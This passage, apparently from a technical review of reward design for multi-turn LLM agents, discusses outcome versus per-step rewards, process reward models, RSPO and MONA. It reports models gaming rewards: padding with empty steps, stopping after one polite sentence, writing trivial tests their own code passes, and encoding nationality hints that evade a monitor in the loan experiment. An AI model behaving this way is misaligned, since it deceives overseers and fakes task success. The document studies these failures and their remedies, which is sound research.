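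The proof assumes that the data were collected in advance and that everything a good policy would do appears in them reasonably often. It also assumes that one of the reward models is exactly right, and that each step's reward depends only on the current state and action. Jia and colleagues leave learning from new rollouts to future work.

Coverage is a serious problem for language models. Their state usually includes the whole conversation, so different openings never lead to the same state, and covering every action means covering every conversation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for the case where each token is an action. Outcome data may still be almost as good as step data in that case, but both might require an impossible number of rollouts. The guarantee also allows for a large gap between the two on long jobs, since tripling the number of turns multiplies the rollouts it requires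 by 27.

The theorem also has little bearing on a job with a single verdict at the end. The step data in its comparison are the true rewards for each step. For the coder and the tester, these are a row of zeros followed by the verdict, so they add nothing to the outcome data. A critic or an AI judge instead estimates how much each turn improved the team's chances, so the theorem doesn't show that such estimates are unnecessary.

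A second result from the same paper does concern such estimates. If the trainer rewards each action with its advantage under any fixed policy, the best policy stays the same, because on average this is equivalent to potential-based shaping with the fixed policy's value as the potential.

Rewarding each action with its $Q$ value, the chance of success after the action, can fail. Suppose a team that starts with a 40% chance of success chooses between two three-turn plans:

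| Plan | $Q$ after each turn | Sum of $Q$ values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Bold | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The bold plan looks bad at first only because the fixed policy rarely finds the right last move. The bold plan always succeeds and the safe plan succeeds 60% of the time, but adding up the $Q$ values favors the safe plan because it counts the same chance of success three times. Jia and colleagues prove that such a mistake can reduce the reward by at least a third of the maximum. This matters in practice because trainers often score a step by continuing from it many times and counting the successes, which estimates $Q$ rather than the advantage.

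### When totals are much worse

A team in training produces its own data, so that data may not cover the good choices. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Its algorithm looks for the most optimistic estimates of values and rewards that still fit the results so far, then tries the policy that is best under those estimates. On a 15-turn job, each round takes 15 rollouts. The first follows the new policy for one turn before switching to a fixed policy, the second follows it for two turns, and so on.

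The number of rollouts this takes grows with the cube of the number of turns and with a coefficient called coverability, which is low if a single mixture of situations and actions resembles what every policy under consideration would encounter. The candidates must also include the true values and rewards, and a further set of candidates must include the result of looking one turn ahead from any value estimate. The last condition is unnecessary if actions have predictable results, which is true of writing the next token but not of asking a client a question.

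Chen and colleagues also show that the obvious approach, learning a reward model from the outcomes and then using it to explore, can fail. In the worst case, the reward model is wrong and the agent keeps exploring places where it learns nothing that would correct the error, no matter how many rollouts it gets. Their algorithm avoids this by choosing the values and the reward model together. A trainer who fits a turn scorer to early rollouts and never updates it could have the same problem.

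Even with the best possible algorithm, learning from outcome data can take far more rollouts than learning from step data. Chen and colleagues construct a problem with only two turns, in which the learner already knows how actions change the state. The reward for an action is a weighted sum of $d$ features passed through a fixed curve. With a reward after each turn, the number of rollouts needed grows roughly with $d^2$. With only the total reward, it grows at least exponentially in $d$. This is consistent with the positive result, presumably because coverability is enormous in such problems.

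Outcome-only rewards can therefore be a fundamental obstacle even when the job is short. The construction is a worst case, though, and doesn't show how often real jobs resemble it. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than the information in the data. SWEET-RL outperformed multi-turn DPO, which learned from the same conversations and final rewards, but SWEET-RL's critic also had access to the answers, so the result doesn't clearly support their suggestion.

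### Partial credit for a finished attempt

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied both the reward and the model's starting ability. They trained single models on two small tasks, reciting a particular movie quote and solving one 2025 AIME problem whose answer is 117. Before reinforcement learning, they trained one copy of each model to produce the target more often and another copy to avoid it.

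In the AIME experiment, the sparse reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. The dense reward gave up to 0.6 for five milestones in the solution, such as finding the relationship between the two unknowns, and 1 for the right answer. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that reached the right answer.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Taught the answer | Unmodified | Taught to avoid it |
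|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The unmodified model almost always failed with the outcome-only reward and almost always succeeded with the dense reward. The model that had already learned to produce the answer about a quarter of the time did not need the dense reward. Its results with the two rewards differed by one attempt in 128.

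However, a 32-billion-parameter AI judge gave the dense reward as one score after reading each finished attempt, not as a reward for each step. The experiment therefore shows the value of partial credit at the end, as in TheAgentCompany's checkpoints, not of earlier feedback. The researchers also designed the milestones for this one problem, whose solution they knew, and tested the model on the same problem. A professional team would need milestones that work on jobs it has never seen.

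The movie quote task shows a limit of partial credit. The dense reward measured how many single-character edits would turn the model's text into the quote. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B's success rate rose from 0.5% to 10.0% with the sparse reward and to 48.8% with the dense one. But the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which never produced the quote in 10,000 attempts before training, stayed at zero with both. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behavior that the original model almost never produces. Their results support this for models that start with success rates of around 0.5% to 4%, but not for models that start at zero.

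An improvement after outcome-only training is not enough to show that a Qwen model learned from the reward. In the same paper, Clay and colleagues gave models random rewards, which contain no information about the task. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on maths when it trained on only 100 maths prompts, apparently because training reinforced the answers it was already most likely to give. With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one maths benchmark and got worse on another. A different model, OLMo 3, fell from 86% to about 32% on school maths problems after training on 100 maths prompts with random rewards. Reinforcing answers a model already favours is unlikely to explain a jump as large as the one on Sokoban, but for gains of a few points on maths benchmarks, a run with random rewards would be a useful check.

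### When outcome-only training stalls

Outcome-only training stalls if the team almost never succeeds within the number of rollouts the trainer can run. There is no fixed success rate below which this happens. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% on the movie quote task and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward, while the AIME model started at 3.9% and reached only 10.2%.

Some stalled runs may only be slow. In a simple model of policy-gradient learning, a small success rate $p$ grows at a speed proportional to $p^2$, because successes are rare and each one raises the success rate only slightly. The time before learning takes off is therefore inversely proportional to the starting rate. Qwen2-7B spent about 40 updates on a plateau before it began to improve quickly. At Qwen3-1.7B's starting rate, the same plateau would last about 290 updates. The models differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests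 that training longer can sometimes replace a dense reward when rollouts take little compute. When rollouts take a lot of compute, demonstrations, easier jobs or a stronger language model can get a team started without changing the reward.

A team that succeeds fairly often can still stop improving if noise from other turns and agents makes it hard to tell which actions helped. This may have happened with ordinary GRPO on CodeContests, where the untrained team already solved more than one problem in six. AT-GRPO's remedy takes little compute only if the trainer can score each candidate immediately.

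Outcome-only training can also get stuck just short of success, because near misses score the same zero as hopeless attempts. Partial credit rewards near misses more, but it does not guarantee that the model will reach the right answer. In the AIME experiment, the model that had learned to avoid the right answer, 117, raised its average dense reward to about 0.6 but still never gave that answer. A response earns 0.6 for reaching all five milestones, or for answering 118, a near miss that counts one solution twice.

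## How per-step rewards distort what is learned

When the model in that AIME experiment collected partial credit for a wrong answer, it was *reward hacking*, which means that a policy raises its measured reward without doing what the trainer wanted. Outcome rewards can be hacked too, but a reward for every turn gives the policy many more scores to exploit, and most of them are rough estimates. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies cases by the bias responsible, such as a bias towards a certain length. The effect of the scores also depends on how the trainer uses them. Adding them up can do damage even when they are accurate, and inaccurate scores can still help if the trainer stops using them in time.

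### Scores that keep rising while success falls

Liu, Guo and colleagues at Tencent (*RSPO*, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated shop where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product. In one run, the only reward came from a scorer that rated every step. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the average score kept rising.

The scorer was the same kind as SPA-RL's, so its step scores roughly added up to the true final reward on the stored rollouts it had learned from. But training changes how the agent behaves. Suppose a useful question correctly scores 0.1, and of fifty kinds of useless message, one mistakenly scores 0.2 and the rest score about zero. If that one message is rare in the stored rollouts, the mistake hardly affects the scorer's measured accuracy. Training then makes the message more common because it has the highest score. The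 scorer may be good enough for the first few updates, but after a hundred the agent may be sending that message instead of asking the useful question.

### Extra steps that earn extra reward

As in MAPPA, an agent has an incentive to take extra turns whenever the trainer adds up mostly positive scores and the agent controls the number of steps, even if every score is fair.

Gao, Xu and colleagues documented an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step. A process reward model scored the steps. Another model labelled its training data by continuing from each step eight times, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A pointless step passes this test easily, because it doesn't stop a later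 attempt from succeeding.

The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. One published solution contains lines such as "Step nothing" and earned a total reward of 146.42. Its last few useless steps scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but even at 0.12, 42 such steps are worth more than a correct answer.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

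$$\min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$$

Without clipping, two actions that score 0.6 each earn more than a single action that does the whole job and scores 0.9. With clipping at a threshold of 0.7, the two actions earn −0.2 in total and the single action earns 0, so the shorter rollout earns more. However, the trainer has to choose the threshold, and all steps that score above it earn the same reward, however good they are.

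*Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, $r_k - r_{k+1}$, except that the second-to-last step earns its full score and the last step earns no process reward. The process rewards from step $k$ onwards therefore add up to $r_k$, however many steps follow.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% |
| Outcome and raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
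| Outcome and Clip | 30.3% |
| Outcome and Delta | 30.7% |
| Outcome, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but the best result is only 0.9 points above outcome-only training. With 5,000 test problems, that is about one standard error. The combination improved results in almost every comparison across six models, so it probably has a real but small benefit.

Delta looks like potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. Shaping would reward each step by $r_k - r_{k-1}$, its improvement over the previous step, and the guarantee about best policies does not extend to Delta. Delta also leaves the model an incentive to pad its answer with pointless steps. If the model writes a pointless step that scores 0.9 before answering, it gets an extra 0.9 in total reward from that point on. The matching deduction falls on the previous step, which is already written, so PPO does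 not count it against the pointless one. Training with Delta alone stayed stable for five passes through the data, so this incentive did not take over. Clipping the scores before applying Delta removes the incentive, because a step that scores above the threshold then adds no reward.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Another remedy is to stop adding. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, value a solution by its lowest-scoring step. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

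$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

A failed nine-step solution illustrates the difference between adding up step scores and worst-step scoring. The first three steps only planned the work, and the other six tried to carry it out. When the trainer added up the scores, the planning steps had returns of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and all six working steps had negative returns. An update would therefore have taught the model to plan and then stop. With a version of worst-step scoring, all nine returns were negative, and the largest penalty fell on the first wrong step.

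In training, the summed scores caused a collapse after 25 updates, while worst-step scoring remained stable for more than 200. It also reached the accuracy of outcome-only training on one benchmark in about 30% of the updates, which is good evidence that dense rewards can speed up learning. (The scorer itself had learned from a large set of steps that people had labelled by hand.)

Process scores alone gave no higher final results than outcome rewards alone. With outcome rewards, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.3 on five maths benchmarks. The paper reports an average of 49.3 with process scores, but the five results it lists also average 48.3.

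Worst-step scoring eventually failed too. After about 270 updates, models trained only on process scores began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow. A polite phrase contains no mistakes, so its worst step still scores well.

Adding outcome rewards for 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3. Nine more correct answers on AMC23, a set of 40 problems, account for 4.5 points of the 5-point gain. With two other base models, the mixture beat the better of the two rewards used alone by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps. But it didn't keep training stable at every setting. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, long and repetitive answers began to pass the answer checker, and training collapsed within five updates.

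Worst-step scoring would also penalize teams that repair their own mistakes. Suppose one team's coder writes a bad draft that scores 0.2, then repairs it, and the team succeeds. Another team takes three mediocre turns that score 0.5 each and fails. Worst-step scoring ranks the failed team higher. It also gives the repair a return of zero, because it comes after the worst turn.

### Scorers that miss some kinds of error

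Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how easily a policy can fool process reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's rating as the reward. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success, so they used its rating of the last step. Qwen's looks for the first mistake, so they used its lowest rating for any step.

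With the Skywork scorer, the average rating rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the rating reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", and stop. Cheng and colleagues saw nearly the same failure with worst-step scoring, using a different scorer.

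To find out what the Skywork scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's 0.641, and the reworded ones 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% did not come from solving the problems either, since accuracy stayed close to zero. The low accuracy alone doesn't show that the scorer held the model back, because AIME is very hard for such a small model and there was no run with outcome rewards for comparison. The clearest evidence that it did is the policy that stopped trying to solve anything.

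These scorers respond to some reasoning errors, so Tiwari and colleagues go too far in concluding that they detect fluent writing rather than check reasoning. In their tests, changing the numbers in a problem but not in its solution lowered the Qwen scorer's rating by 0.85 on average, while rewording an ordinary solution changed it by only 0.01. But removing the problem altogether barely changed its rating, and the Skywork scorer often missed invented assumptions. A scorer can catch most kinds of error and still be a poor training reward, because the policy can exploit any one kind it misses.

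Larger scorers may be harder to exploit. A sequence of 100 tokens, chosen to raise the rating of wrong solutions, increased the small Skywork scorer's average rating of eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The best sequence for the 7-billion-parameter version raised the average only from 0.32 to 0.39.

A trainer can also keep retraining the scorer on the policy's latest work, which Cheng and colleagues recommend but did not test. They did compare their models with one trained by PRIME, a method that updates its scorer throughout training. The PRIME model averaged 48.9 on the five benchmarks, barely more than their own outcome-only model. The two models had different training data and settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of retraining. PRIME also needs outcome rewards to update its scorer, and a team that almost never succeeds gets few useful ones.

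*HARVE* (2026) makes a reward model more robust without retraining it. It compares a small number of good answers with answers that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in the model's internal activations that separate the two groups, and removes those directions from the model's final layer. This worked on eight general reward models, but it requires examples of each exploit, so a new exploit could still work.

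Another option is to reward good steps only if the result passes a check. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for writing code, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for reasoning depends on what happens when the program runs. This keeps polite sentences and empty answers from earning reward, but it can make rewards sparse again. If a team succeeds 0.5% of the time and only successful rollouts qualify, 99.5% of rollouts earn no process reward.

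### An agent that makes its partner's job harder

A local reward can harm a team even if it is perfectly accurate. Suppose the tester earns 0.1 for each of its ten tests that the current program passes. If it writes trivial tests, the program passes all ten, and the team then succeeds 20% of the time. If it writes demanding tests, the program passes six, but the coder learns about its bugs and the team succeeds 50% of the time. The tester also receives the team reward of 1 for a success:

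| Tests | Local reward | Expected team reward | Total for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Demanding | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The tester learns to write trivial tests and leaves the coder to find its own bugs. This distortion occurs whenever an action gains an agent more local reward than it loses in team reward. Doubling the team reward would fix this example, but as with shaping that omits the final charge, the increase needed is much larger when success is rare.

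*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in an experiment at Google DeepMind. A single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. An AI judge rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed.

With ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same expected output, so almost any program could pass them. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on good tests that the model had not seen. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they say affected its learning in subtle ways.

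The trivial tests made the second reward easier to get but did not earn the model more themselves, so the cause differs slightly from the one in the table. A tester and a coder on separate models would have the same incentive if they shared a reward based on the tester's tests. Zhao and colleagues avoided this in their coding team by basing the team reward on trusted tests.

### A temporary reward for working in parallel

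Some developers add a reward for a way of working, then withdraw it. Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 as an orchestrator, which divides a job among subagents that run at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* gives the reward, based on the company's public description:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

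The first term is the result of the task. The second rewards finishing in less time than the same work would take in sequence, and the third rewards the orchestrator when all the subagents it launches complete their work.

The second term encourages the orchestrator to try parallel work early in training. An orchestrator that never divides a job can't learn when dividing it helps, and a policy can stop using a strategy very quickly. *ParaVT* (2026) trained models to call tools while analysing video, and one model went from 2.5 tool calls per rollout to none within seven updates. A penalty for skipping tools kept the model calling them, but the calls remained badly formatted. The third term in the Kimi reward is meant to discourage *pseudo-parallelism*, in which the work only appears to be parallel.

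The orchestrator could start too many subagents or pad the work to collect the extra rewards. Suppose a job succeeds 80% of the time with one agent and 70% when the orchestrator divides it, but dividing it earns a bonus of 0.2. The expected reward is then 0.9 for dividing the job and 0.8 for leaving it whole. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights on both extra rewards to zero, a technique called *annealing*. In the example, leaving the job whole becomes the better choice once the bonus falls below 0.1.

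Annealing the per-step rewards removes the incentive to divide jobs needlessly, but the orchestrator may keep doing so if it succeeds just as often, because the task reward does not penalize the extra division. The trainer also has to time the withdrawal well, because the team then learns from the task reward alone, which must no longer be sparse. According to the survey, Moonshot published too few details and ablations for others to reproduce the training, so it is unclear how much the temporary rewards helped.

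*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 had the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents. Kimi K2.5's training bonus may have left it with a habit of starting too many subagents, but Qwen3.5, which has no known bonus of this kind, also ran unusually many. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) avoids such a bonus by training an orchestrator and its subagents on outcomes alone, and it measures the speedup without rewarding it.

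### Exploring with one reward and learning from another

Liu and colleagues at Tencent found a way to use a scorer without letting it decide what the final policy learns. Their method, Reward-Swap Policy Optimization (RSPO), repeats the following loop:

1. A copy of the policy trains on the scorer's ratings for three updates.
2. The copy attempts a batch of tasks, and the trainer replaces the ratings of these rollouts with their true outcome rewards.
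3. The original policy trains on outcome rewards for three updates. Seven eighths of the data are its own rollouts, and the rest are the copy's most successful ones.
4. The trainer discards the copy and starts again from the updated policy.

If the copy learns to exploit the scorer, its useless rollouts receive low outcome rewards and the trainer rarely selects them. If the copy instead finds a new way to succeed, the original policy can learn from those rollouts. The table gives success rates with and without RSPO on WebShop and on ALFWorld, the household text game, averaged over three runs.

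| Algorithm and model size | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5B | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% |
| PPO, 1.5B | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% |
| GRPO, 7B | 78.4% → 80.2% | 68.5% → 75.0% |
| PPO, 7B | 80.7% → 83.1% | 70.6% → 74.0% |

Many of these gains could individually be due to chance, but RSPO did better in all 12 of the paper's comparisons, including four with another algorithm. The larger model gained less on average, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater ability to find varied solutions without help.

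RSPO also needs more rollouts. With the published settings, one loop takes 896, compared with 384 for three updates of ordinary GRPO. An ablation on WebShop helps separate the effect of the extra rollouts from that of the scorer. When the copy trained on outcome rewards instead of ratings, the success rate was 64.1%, about the same as for GRPO alone. With ratings, it was 70.6%. The difference is less than two standard errors, but it suggests the scorer contributed something that the extra rollouts did not.

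The method works only within narrow limits. In a separate set of WebShop runs, GRPO reached a success rate of 61.7% and RSPO reached 66.4%. RSPO's gain over GRPO disappeared when the copy and the original each trained for five or ten updates at a time instead of three, perhaps because the copy had begun to exploit the scorer. Taking a quarter of the data from the copy instead of an eighth reduced RSPO's success rate to 54.7%. Adding a lot of noise to the ratings reduced it to 60.9%, which is below GRPO's rate, though Liu and colleagues call the drop moderate.

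RSPO still depends on the copy sometimes succeeding. The experiments trained single agents, so they don't show whether the method works with partners that change during training.

### Approval that ignores later results

All the remedies so far assume that per-step rewards should serve the outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that sometimes they should not, because an agent can exploit an outcome reward through a plan that its overseer does not understand. They define a *multi-step reward hack* as an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn its high return, such as writing trivial tests and then a program that passes them. Each step may look acceptable, so a trainer who inspects them separately could miss the plan.

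Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent to choose the action with the highest immediate reward:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is any immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the rest of the job. Later rewards do not count. The agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step without seeing how it turns out.

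In the programming experiment, MONA used the same two rewards as ordinary reinforcement learning. The only difference was that the reward for the program no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. The model had nothing to gain from making the tests trivial, and its programs did much better on the unseen tests, although its measured reward was lower. The judge did not reward thorough tests either, so MONA probably worked by preserving the model's existing habits. It might not have helped a model that wrote trivial tests from the start.

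In a second experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor did not detect the hints. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

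MONA's approval resembles potential-based shaping, since both reward a step for improving future prospects. But if the best policy were to write trivial tests, shaping would keep it the best, whereas MONA is designed to change which policy is best. If the approval always equalled the true future reward, choosing the step with the best immediate reward would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the hacks would return.

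Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this danger in the loan experiment. They based the approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints influenced the copy. Methods that score a turn by playing the job out to the end, such as C3, would therefore lack MONA's protection. MAPPA comes closer to that protection, since its judge sees the final result only when scoring the last agent. But MAPPA also credits each action with the agent's later scores, so an agent can still gain from setting up an easy next turn.

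An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a mistake to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. A coding agent that needed to make two strange-looking changes before a successful third would get low approval for the first two and learn to avoid them. Inaccurate approval also makes ordinary tasks harder. In a small grid game, agents with noisier approval had to look further ahead to do the task well, which made reward hacking more likely.

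MONA does not protect against hacks that take a single step. The programming model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. An AI judge that rewards fluent nonsense would also train the agent to write it, as the process reward models did. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers rely on better monitoring for the systems of that time. They reserved MONA for much more capable systems, and for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the trainer does not trust the monitor to catch them all.
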